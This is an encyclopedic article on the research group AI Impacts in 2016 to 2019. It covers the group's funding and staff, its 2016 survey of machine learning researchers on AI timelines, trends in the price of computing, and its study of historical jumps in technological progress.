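# AI Impacts from 2016 to 2019: the research group after its first expert survey

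## The organisation, its people and its money

AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, California, that works on factual questions about when advanced artificial intelligence will arrive, how fast it will improve after that, and what it will do to the economy and to people. Katja Grace, whose background is in philosophy, economics and human ecology, started it in 2014 with Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want). Grace is still its lead researcher. The group is known mainly for its surveys of machine learning researchers. It ran the first in 2016, and the paper on the results got a lot of press coverage in 2017. By the end of 2019, AI Impacts had grown from a spare room and a part-time salary to several researchers and more than $300,000 a year in spending.

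According to AI Impacts, Grace and Christiano first wanted the project to compare charitable causes by setting out a structured argument for each one and revising it through discussion. When they came to the risks of AI, they found very little research or writing on the subject, although many decisions, including their own, depended on it. So they narrowed the project to AI. They also replaced the structured arguments, which had proved fragile, with a looser set of linked pages.

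AI Impacts is formally a project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that does mathematical research on AI safety. MIRI receives the group's grants and manages its finances, but AI Impacts raises its own money and has a separate budget, much smaller than MIRI's.

### Timelines, takeoff and the reference pages

AI timelines and takeoff are recurring topics in the group's work. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, usually that of humans. Someone who gives human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040 has a shorter timeline than someone who says 2080. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people disagree about whether it would take weeks or decades. The two questions are separate, so human-level AI could be sixty years away and still become far more capable within a month of arriving.

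When human-level AI arrives and how fast takeoff is both matter to anyone deciding how to commit money or a career. A foundation with $10 million to spend on making AI safe should probably pay people who can do the work now if human-level AI is ten years off. If it is sixty years off, the foundation may do more good by training students, or by saving the money until researchers have a better idea of what the systems will look like. A slow takeoff would leave years to find and fix faults in nearly human-level systems, whereas in a fast one the protections would have to be ready beforehand.

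AI Impacts names researchers, philanthropists and policy-makers as its intended readers, and calls public discussion of these questions "highly fragmented and of limited credibility". Kumar (2016) made a similar case in *AI Researcher Katja Grace*, a project summary for the Future of Life Institute, which was then funding the group. Kumar wrote that there had been very little research on when the transition to such machines would happen or how to make it go well.

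Most of the group's website consists of reference pages, each on a single issue or body of evidence. On each page, the staff set out what is known, try to reach a reasonable view and point to the disagreements that remain, and they revise the page as they learn more. They published the page on the 2016 survey in June of that year, for example, and later changed it substantially. These revisions help readers who want the current view, but those who want to know what the group thought in 2017 may find that the old text is gone. The separate blog carries news, guest posts and looser arguments. Readers confused the two often enough that Grace (2018), in *Occasional update July 5 2018*, put a picture of a duck in a blog post to distinguish it from the "very serious and authoritative reference pages".

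### Staff and premises

In July 2015 the group could afford one part-time researcher. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) expected two new grants to cover that post until September 2016, with a little left over for workshops and the website. By November two software engineers had moved from Seattle to Berkeley and joined "to try out research" (Grace, 2015, *Recently at AI Impacts*). Stephanie Zolayvar, from Google, sorted through interviews with AI researchers, looked into supposed cases of sudden technological progress and wrote a glossary of AI risk. John Salvatier, from Amazon, interviewed researchers with Grace and helped design what became the 2016 survey.

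Finan Adamson and Michael Wulfsohn also appear in the 2016 archive of AI Impacts. Adamson took part in a conversation with Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote a post about it. Wulfsohn, an Australian economist formerly at the Central Bank of Lesotho, argued that friendly AI (AI whose goals are good for people) is a public good, which private companies tend to undersupply. He also worked on what it would cost to make human extinction less likely. AI Impacts estimated that year that lowering the probability by 0.01% would cost between $1.1 billion and $3.5 trillion a year.

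Justis Mills joined in 2017 to do odd jobs, including checking the site for obviously false claims. Tegan McCaslin was working there by July 2018, and wrote about neuroanatomy and genetics. One of her pages estimated the total length of the fibres that carry signals around the brain, which is relevant to working out how much hardware would match it. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, became an occasional consultant and reviewed articles like hers. At around the same time, Wulfsohn was leaving for a PhD. AI Impacts had two part-time employees in 2018.

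The staff grew in 2019, when Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Robert Long were all publishing for the group. It is less clear whether the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo contributed during these years. AI Impacts names Kokotajlo as a past contributor, but its list gives no dates and omits Long, who co-wrote two pieces published in 2019. The group's publications from that year don't show whether Kokotajlo was contributing by then, because much of its work was still unpublished.

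For most of this time AI Impacts had no conventional office. Its "implicit office", as Grace called it, was a spare room in her house until 2018, when it moved to McCaslin's house. The staff also tried working alongside other people in Berkeley concerned about AI, and did some co-working with Oxford, which was promising but far from California.

### The 2017 paper in the press

The group worked out of a spare room, but its paper on the survey made international headlines. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which the group wrote with researchers at Yale and Oxford, was the 16th most discussed journal article of 2017 according to Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research in the news and online. Altmetric recorded 137 news stories. *Media*, the press page on Grace's website, has an abridged list of 27 items from outlets including the BBC, Newsweek, New Scientist and the Daily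 Mail.

According to most of the headlines that gave a date, AI would beat people at everything in 45 years, or by 2060. Only two on the list, from TechRepublic and CTV News, mentioned that the researchers saw a 50% chance of this happening by then. The Register told its readers that their jobs might go within 120 years. Both numbers came from the same survey, which asked two differently worded questions, so newspapers could leave readers with very different impressions by accurately reporting one answer or the other.

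Grace recalled being "relatively in favor of not writing a paper about" the survey, but by July 2018 she thought she had probably been wrong. Journalists were writing to her "endlessly", and she had been invited to give talks, to appear on the radio and to go to Chile. The survey results were already on the website in some form, but it was apparently the paper that brought them to the press's attention. This counts against the group's usual way of publishing if the aim is to reach people who do not already read the site.

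### Grants and spending

The most regular donor in these years was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI among other causes. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) lists the first grant as $32,000. In 2018 the foundation renewed its support with $100,000 over two years. Another donor gave $39,000 for specific projects from the group's list of research ideas.

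Adam Gleave's gift came from a donor lottery. In such a lottery, people pay into a pool, and the winner recommends where the whole pool should go, as *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* (SamDeere, 2017) explains. The chance of winning is proportional to the payment. A person who puts $5,000 into a pool of $100,000 has a 5% chance of directing all of it, so the expected sum is the same as with an ordinary gift, but only the winner needs to spend weeks studying charities. Gleave won the 2017–18 lottery, whose pool was $100,000 according to *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery*, and divided the money among several organisations, so AI Impacts received only part of it. Shulman, the group's consultant, had described the idea in 2016 and had run the first donor lottery with Christiano, the group's co-founder.

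The Survival and Flourishing Fund became a donor at the end of the period. Its *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $70,000 for AI Impacts, with MIRI as the receiving charity.

| Date | Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Future of Humanity Institute | $8,700 | Work until September 2015 |
| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $49,310 | The year after that |
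| December 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $32,000 | General support |
| June 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 | General support over two years |
| By July 2018 | Another donor | $39,000 | Specific research projects |
| 2018 | Gleave | Part of $100,000 | Donor lottery |
| Late 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $70,000 | General support |

AI Impacts had other income besides these gifts. It spent around $90,000 in 2018 and ended the year with just over $400,000. The gifts in the table up to that point total at most $329,000, counting Gleave's entire pool. Even if the group had spent nothing in earlier years, only $239,000 of that would have remained after the 2018 spending, so other donors must have supplied at least $160,000 of the reserve.

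For 2019 the group planned to spend about $360,000 and hire several people. It spent $316,398, 12% less than planned and three and a half times what it spent in 2018. In December 2019 it had $269,590 in cash and pledges, enough for about ten months of its planned 2020 spending of about $325,000. Its reserves had fallen by only about $130,000 over the year, so it must have received roughly $185,000 in new gifts. This was a healthy sum for such a small charity, but not enough to sustain the larger staff.

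None of the donors in the table is on record as giving the press attention to the 2017 paper as a reason for funding AI Impacts, though the timing fits. Open Philanthropy's second grant, in 2018, was three times the size of its first, but had to last two years. Open Philanthropy describes it as a discretionary renewal of its earlier support, to be used for strategic questions about the risks of advanced AI, and mentions neither the survey nor the coverage. AI Impacts itself treated the attention as a credential. On its page for job applicants, it lists the survey first among past projects and cites the Altmetric rank. In later years Open Philanthropy also made a grant of $345,000 specifically for the expert survey.

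### Whether the group could grow

Gleave (2018) explained the reasoning behind the lottery gifts in *2017 donor lottery report*, mainly for other donors, because several of the chosen organisations still needed money. Gleave was impressed by AI Impacts' work but sceptical that the group could scale up. One general reason for such doubts is that a very small organisation often owes its output to an unusually able founder, and later hires are likely to be closer to average. The founder also loses research time to managing them. In July 2018 Grace was already jokingly complaining about how fast McCaslin sent her long articles to review.

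The year 2019 was a first test, and the public record tends to support the sceptics. In 2018, on $90,000, the group published Grace's long examination of the arguments for a sudden jump in AI progress, McCaslin's work on brain fibres, an estimate of when hardware would match the brain at the cost of a human worker, and several historical cases of abrupt technological change. In 2019, on more than three times the money, it published Korzekwa's analysis of whether DeepMind's program AlphaStar had played the video game StarCraft II on equal terms with humans, a list by Long and Bergal of arguments that current methods would not lead to human-level AI, and an interview with a sceptic of AI risk. It also published pages on the history of economic growth and on attendance at AI conferences. The group published about as many pieces in 2019 as in 2018, and none was obviously more substantial than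 Grace's essay.

Most of the work of 2019, however, was still unpublished in December. The group had just hired people and started them on long projects, so it would be unfair to conclude from a year-end count of publications that the extra $226,000 had bought nothing. Still, a donor deciding that winter whether to give could not read the unpublished work and had to take its value largely on trust.

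Money was not a lasting obstacle. By July 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given the group more than $450,000, according to *AI Impacts (Organisation)*, well over twice what Open Philanthropy had given by then. Open Philanthropy gave another $620,000 in 2023. The group took on more researchers in those years but did not stay large. AI Impacts now lists Grace as its only researcher, with two people in support roles.

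## The 2016 expert survey and the price of computing

In 2016 and 2017, AI Impacts tried two ways to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. It asked people who build AI, and it extrapolated from things that had improved steadily for decades, such as the price of computing. Both times, it had trouble establishing exactly what it was measuring.

### Who answered, and what they were asked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) replied. The survey took about 12 minutes. Each person received a random subset of the questions, so many results are based on few answers. For example, only 24 people gave a forecast for StarCraft.

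Respondents had fewer citations on average than a sample of nonrespondents (about 2,700 against 4,500) and fewer years in the field (8.6 against 11.1). Grace and colleagues call these differences small, though they seem larger than that. But neither citations nor seniority predicted how soon a researcher expected human-level AI, so the skew probably did little harm to the results.

The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. This definition is stricter than the one in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which asked about machines that could do most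 professions as well as a typical person.

Half of the researchers named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average reached 10% after nine years and 50% after 45 years, in 2061. That is not quite the date a typical respondent would give. For example, if one researcher thinks HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 and another says 10%, the average for 2040 is 50%, although neither gave that figure.

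### The forecasts

Researchers expected 20 of 32 narrower tasks to be feasible within ten years. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it in under a year, should it choose to. They expected machines to translate languages by 2024 and write high-school essays by 2026, but not to write a bestselling book until 2049. Among whole jobs, they expected machines to match truck drivers by 2027, retail workers by 2031 and surgeons by 2053.

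Forecasts varied with where respondents had studied. Those who took their first degree in Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took it in North America. Many of those who had studied in Asia were working elsewhere by the time of the survey, so the gap is not simply a difference between Asian and American labs.

The median researcher gave a 20% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI on humanity would be extremely good and a 5% chance that it would be extremely bad (e.g. human extinction). AI Impacts got the same 5% six years later in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, though it noted that a similar survey had found 2%. One concern is that people who fear AI are more likely to answer such surveys. Grace responds to this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written in October 2025, with data from the 2023 survey, in which respondents who had thought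 little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

### Two questions about nearly the same thing

Some of the researchers answered a question about full automation of labour instead of HLMI. Full automation is the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers put it 122 years away, 77 years later than HLMI. Yet it should come no later than HLMI, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

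The raw answers also show the gap, so the curve-fitting did not create it. Among people who gave probabilities for fixed dates, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10%, and the median chance of full automation was 0.01%. People who named years gave HLMI an even chance within 40 years, but gave the automation of a single occupation, AI researcher, an even chance within 50.

This is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is worded. Grace had several guesses about the cause. The word "task" may make people think of something that takes five minutes, whereas a surgeon has to follow a plan for hours. The question about full automation also came after questions about four particular jobs and one about which job would be automated last, so these respondents had been thinking about hard cases. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) later added in *Thousands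 of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that some people may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions. Nobody has settled which of these explanations is right.

Researchers also gave earlier dates when asked for years than when asked for probabilities. Those asked for the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing typically said 40 years from then, but those asked for the chance within 40 years typically said 30%. Grace suspected that people like to give low probabilities to whatever date they are shown. Earlier surveys had nearly always asked for years, and about tasks rather than occupations, the combination that produces the earliest dates.

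### Why Grace gave the answers little weight

A year after the paper came out, Grace discussed it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in the episode *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). She called the researchers' dates for human-level AI "a small amount of evidence" and would not use them as a main guess. Besides the framing effects, she pointed out that the answers varied so widely that most of them must be wrong. Respondents seemed unaware of how much they disagreed, since more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical researcher. They had also barely had time to think, and expertise in machine learning does not make someone an expert in predicting when it will reach a distant goal.

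She did think the answers could rule some things out. If human-level AI were only a few years off, she would expect many more researchers to say so.

The paper is more optimistic about expert forecasts. Its discussion section notes that political experts have done worse than crude extrapolation, but argues that technological progress is often regular over the long run and that averaging many forecasts improves on a random individual's. A forum comment, *Does the AI survey paper say experts are biased in any direction?*, objected that readers of the paper would not learn of Grace's doubts. The objection seems fair. Averaging reduces error when people err in different directions, as they do when guessing how many jellybeans are in a jar. It can't remove an error that everyone shares because they all read the same question, and a gap of 77 years suggests that such errors were large.

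### How the forecasts have held up

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year over six years, then by 13 years in the next year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the 2024 round, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The gap between the answers to the two questions was still about 70 years in 2023.

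A separate survey in 2019, shortly before large language models took off, questioned some of the 2016 respondents again. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* reports that their combined forecast for HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076.

The HLMI forecasts can't be checked yet, but the forecasts for narrower tasks can be compared with later forecasts and, in a few cases, with what happened. In 2016 researchers expected AI to take 43 years, until about 2059, to routinely come up with and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals. Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected this to take 22 years, until about 2045, and expected solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, to take 27 years.

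*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave it an 81% chance, and another quarter gave it a 30% chance.

Two of the forecasts about games can be compared with later results. The researchers expected AI to beat the best humans at Angry Birds within three years, but two years later humans were still substantially better. They gave StarCraft II six years, and in January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had won all ten games against two professional players. Later that year, Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts argued in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that the terms were unequal. AlphaStar could take in the whole visible map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera around it, and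 in short bursts it acted faster and more precisely than a human can. A version that had to use the camera lost its one exhibition match. The survey had also specified play from a video of the screen, but AlphaStar received the state of the game as data. The ten wins therefore didn't meet the forecast as the survey worded it, though someone scoring it from the headlines would have marked it as met three years early.

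Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better than the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions), but still expected slower progress than occurred. This supports Grace's low opinion of the exact dates. It also counts somewhat against her idea that researchers would notice if something big was close, since they underestimated progress even over the next year and a half.

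### The price of computing

Researchers in the 2016 survey also answered a question about what drives AI progress. Their median estimate was that AI would have made half as much progress if the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 over the past decade instead of a factor of 20. If this is even roughly right, knowing the future price of computing would help in forecasting AI progress.

In late 2017, AI Impacts examined the recent trend in price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. It measured this in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) per dollar. Price-performance had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, but AI Impacts found that it was now growing tenfold only every 10 to 16 years.

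The staff concentrated on graphics processors (GPUs) because these gave the most computing for the money. They used two datasets, one of which consisted of specifications and launch prices for Nvidia and AMD GPUs and Intel's Xeon Phi processors, taken mostly from Wikipedia. Depending on how one reads the graph, price-performance had risen either tenfold in ten years or by half an order of magnitude (about threefold) in eight, which gives the range of 10 to 16 years for a tenfold increase.

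The other set came from Passmark, a company that collects benchmark scores. The staff used archived copies of its list of the best-value GPUs and tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50, because the best scores appeared and disappeared in a way that looked like error. This measure doubled every 3.7 years, a rate at which it would rise tenfold in about 12 years.

If computing per dollar grew tenfold every four years, as in the old trend, the same money would buy 1,000 times as much computing after 12 years, and a system that needs $1 billion of hardware today would need $1 million of it. At the newer rate, the same money would buy only 10 times as much after 12 years, and the system would still need $100 million of hardware.

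AI Impacts acknowledged problems with the data. Manufacturers' figures are usually theoretical peaks that real programs do not reach. Some sources reported "FLOPS" without explaining the measure, and the same benchmark could give different results in different years. The staff often got an implausible result, then found and corrected the mistake behind it. They warned that this approach tends to miss mistakes that produce plausible results.

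It is also unclear when the slowdown happened. Neither set of data shows prices falling more slowly towards the end, so either the slower rate had already set in when the data began, around 2011, or part of the difference comes from comparing unlike measures. The figure AI Impacts had given survey respondents as fact only a year earlier, a factor of 20 in a decade, also fits poorly with a slowdown. It means a tenfold improvement every 7.7 years, which is close to the rate AI Impacts gives for the past 75 years, tenfold every eight years.

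The rate of improvement depends on the kind of arithmetic. The 2017 figures are for single-precision (32-bit) numbers, but AI developers were moving to shorter numbers that chips process faster. When Asya Bergal redid the analysis for AI Impacts with data up to 2019, she got a tenfold improvement every 17 years for single precision, but every five years for the half-precision operations most useful in machine learning.

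Later estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fall between the old four-year trend and the slower rate on the 2017 page. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, using 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, found that computing per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, or grew tenfold in eight. A later Epoch AI estimate for machine learning hardware, about 30% a year, implies tenfold growth in nearly nine years. At the Hobbhahn and Besiroglu rate, the same money buys roughly 30 times as much computing after 12 years. The 2017 page was therefore right that the four-year trend had ended, but its estimate of the rate that followed was probably too low.

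### Matching the brain

AI Impacts wanted the price trend partly to estimate when human-level hardware would arrive, meaning hardware that can do as much computing as a human brain and costs no more than a human worker. In 2018 it gave a 30% chance that such hardware already existed, 45% that it would arrive by 2040 and 25% that it would come later. Human-level AI would also require someone to write or train the software.

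The forecast dates vary widely mainly because estimates of the brain's computing power do. AI Impacts had collected published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS, a range of 16 orders of magnitude. If the price of computing falls tenfold every 12 years, the lowest and highest estimates imply dates 192 years apart. At the old rate of tenfold every four years, the dates would still be 64 years apart, so better price data could not have narrowed the forecast much.

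Tegan McCaslin approached the same problem by studying brains. She estimated that about 850,000 kilometres of fibre connect the neurons of a human brain, roughly four-fifths of it in short local connections. Computers spend much of their time moving data, so a machine with enough raw speed could still move data between its parts less well than the brain does. Grace said on the podcast that McCaslin was also studying how clever pigeons are.

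A later estimate supports the view that the necessary hardware already exists. Joseph Carlsmith wrote in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that 10^15 FLOPS would more likely than not be enough to match the brain. Nvidia's H100 chip reaches about that speed at half precision, and by 2025 it could be rented for a few dollars an hour.

### The cost of the largest projects

Developers can buy more chips instead of waiting for prices to fall. In May 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or roughly elevenfold a year. Ryan Carey considered how long this growth could last in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts that July.

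At that pace the computing grows tenfold in just under a year. The cost of the largest project would still rise tenfold about every 15 months if chips became ten times cheaper every four years, and about every 13 months if that took 12 years. The dispute over hardware prices therefore makes little difference here, since the cost would rise from $10 million to $1 trillion in five to six and a half years either way. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years unless AI drastically reshaped the economy. But 3.5 years would let a single experiment use as much computing as it would take to simulate a human mind, neuron by neuron, for 18 years of thought.

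The growth slowed but did not stop. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and the cost of training them about 2.4-fold. Chips were improving by only about 30% a year, so most of the growth came from developers using more chips and running them for longer.

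## The search for sudden jumps in technological progress

Extrapolating a trend such as the price of computing only works if progress stays close to the trend. AI Impacts therefore also spent years looking for technologies that had suddenly jumped ahead of their past trends. If such jumps are common, human-level AI could arrive with little warning, and one developer could end up far ahead of everyone else.

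### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts calls a jump above the past trend a "discontinuity" and measures it in years of progress at the earlier rate. The size is the amount by which the new advance exceeds the level expected from the old trend at that date, divided by the past yearly rate. If a record has risen by 2 units a year and a new machine exceeds the expected level by 30 units, the discontinuity is 15 years, because 30 units would have taken 15 years at the old rate.

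When a trend grows by a steady percentage, the calculation uses doublings instead of units. Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Grace gave the figures in an interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Using History to Chart the Future of AI* (Davey, 2017). The power of explosives per unit of weight had doubled less than twice in the 1,100 years before nuclear weapons, so each doubling took at least 550 years. The first nuclear weapons then added more than eleven doublings at once, or about 6,000 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a later estimate of around 7,000 years.

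The size of a jump can depend heavily on what one measures. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* gives two figures for the Eiffel Tower, which reached 300 metres in 1889. The tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, because that record had risen by only about 23 metres since the tallest Egyptian pyramid. It was only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures still standing. That record had dropped after some record-holding church spires were lost, and was now rising by 2.2 metres a year, from 147 metres in 1874 to 169 in 1884. The tower added another 131 metres in five years, which would have taken 59 years at that rate.

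### How the group collected its cases

The staff gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might contain a jump. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises, and in 2015 offered a bounty. According to the magazine Discover, the bounty paid between $50 and $500 for a strong historical example.

For each case they then needed a measure with usable data. A new cotton gin might change the amount of cotton cleaned per worker per day, the cost of cleaning it or the number of injuries, and the staff often used whichever measure they could find figures for. They avoided measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons. One example in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* is the rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street after her household found a cheap supplier. They also excluded first appearances,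 since going from no scooters to one would count as infinitely many years of progress.

Next they decided by eye whether the earlier data looked like a straight line or exponential growth, and from what date. They did not count progress that only caught up after a stall. They recorded jumps of at least ten years' progress and called those of at least a hundred "large". They called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from a clear trend.

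These judgements can greatly change how large a jump appears. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and on the usual assumptions it was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the size of British warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards infinity at a fixed date, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

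### Is AI a special case?

In mid-2017 nuclear weapons were the only jump Grace knew of that equaled well over a century of progress, and she told Davey that big jumps were "fairly rare". AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which she published in February 2018, starts from this low rate and goes through eleven arguments that AI would be an exception. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly what this report calls human-level AI.)

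One argument starts from human evolution. Humans are vastly better than chimpanzees at some things, such as science, although the two species separated recently on an evolutionary timescale. A small biological change therefore seems to have brought an enormous gain near the human level, and AI might gain just as abruptly when it gets there. Grace replied that evolution was selecting for prospering in the short term, not for science, and that it is unclear whether humans are disproportionately better at prospering than earlier apes were. Engineers who aim at humanlike abilities should be able to build something with a chimpanzee-sized brain that has somewhat worse versions of them. She also thought that much of human success might come from language and shared inventions, not individual intelligence.

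Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, did not find this an intuitive rebuttal, because our ancestors got much better at science very quickly, whatever evolution was selecting for. Grace's reply seems to work only if AI developers work directly on the abilities that matter. Developers of language models first train them to predict text, and many other abilities come as by-products, which is closer to evolution's situation than she assumed. Still, developers constantly test for those abilities, so they are less likely to be surprised.

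Another argument for a sudden jump is that intelligence may be simple. If there is one key algorithm, someone could find it in a single step, and that step would be a huge advance because the algorithm is so valuable. Grace answered that people have invented many simple and valuable things before, yet discontinuities are rare. To expect one here, we would need a reason to think that intelligence is simpler than nearly every other invention, and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

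Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, thought that "discontinuity" was the wrong thing to argue about. He expected different teams to build AI in different ways, and thought that a new design could improve much faster than existing systems from the start and pass all of human knowledge in an afternoon. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, was a rebuilt system that learned faster than its predecessor, AlphaGo. Grace replied that she also usually meant one system doing much better than the previous one. So they agreed on what would be important, but disagreed on how likely a new design is to beat the best existing one by a wide margin. The history of other technologies helps answer this only if AI resembles them. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, compared the dispute to two people who know no nuclear physics guessing at the power of an atomic bomb, one picturing better TNT and the other a small sun.

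The best-known argument is the intelligence explosion. Human brains do the research that improves most technologies, but they don't improve much themselves. AI that does AI research would make better AI, which would do better research, and so on. Grace pointed out that feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast or far enough to dominate the world. She wanted a specific reason to expect this loop to be exceptional, or a model of it based on measured quantities, and knew of neither. The loop also wouldn't strictly produce a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster than the last.

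I think that last point limits the whole investigation more than it limits the argument. Lukas Gloor, who is sympathetic to the idea of a fast takeoff, noted that progress could follow a smooth but very steep curve. A project two months ahead of its rivals might then have a decisive lead without any break in the trend. A low rate of past discontinuities is weak evidence against this scenario.

Grace also considered thresholds, where gradual improvement brings a sudden jump in value, as when boats become able to reach the next island. She used an invented example to argue that value for money might still hardly jump. If a gun that fires at just over 500 metres per second were a hundred times more useful than one just under, manufacturers would pay almost a hundred times as much to make it. They would therefore make it well before it was cheap to make, and buyers would get a much better gun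 at a much higher price.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoother on whatever people care about most, because they search hard for small improvements. Nuclear weapons fit this idea quite well. They brought a jump in explosive power per unit of weight equal to several thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but it is unclear whether they gave more power per dollar. AI Impacts estimated that an extra bomb of the 1946 type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, against roughly $10,500 for TNT itself. But these figures are rough and leave out much of what a conventional bomb costs. And a country that needs to destroy a city with one aircraft may care more about weight than price.

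Grace thought the remaining arguments were mostly weak. AI systems are easy to copy many times, for instance, but so are audio players, and each copy usually replaces something only slightly worse. She had not investigated the claim that AlphaZero was a discontinuity, and wrote that a confirmed case in recent AI would make her think a large jump more likely. She knew of no compelling argument for putting the chance of one above the very low base rate. But many thinkers disagreed, so she concluded that "we consider this an open question". MIRI's researchers posted only brief comments at the time, and Yudkowsky did not reply at length until 2021.

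### What the search found

The group did much of the historical work in 2018 and 2019 and published the overall results in April 2020. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported on 37 trends, though Grace's summary and the main results page both give the number as 38. Ten events had produced a large, robust jump. The jump sizes below come mostly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a page that the staff rewrote for the 2020 results.

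| Year | Advance | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | About 9,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
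| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Another five events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. The Eiffel Tower is in this group because Grace did not consider its 10,000-year figure robust. A further 48 events beat the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the trends were too unclear for this to be remarkable.

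An earlier version of the results page gave a total of 68 discontinuities, 37 of them representing more than a hundred years of progress. These figures are not comparable with the ten because they included jumps that were not robust and counted the same event more than once if it caused jumps in several trends. One tall building, for example, can be a jump in the height of buildings and also in the height of all structures. Counted in the same way, the 2020 results have 88 jumps from 63 events.

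Grace concluded that discontinuities were "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". Many of the large ones were in measures that few people needed to improve. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun sent shells 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but its payload was small and it could barely aim at anything smaller than a city. The first telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. None of the six trends that AI Impacts classed as measuring a product's main performance had a large jump.

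The transatlantic cases fit the 2018 argument less well because they do look like threshold effects. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so was around four times faster than the best liner. The first intercontinental missile cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace noted that someone watching rockets could have predicted that jump, because rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds. A jump in one measure can therefore be predictable if people also watch the measures behind it.

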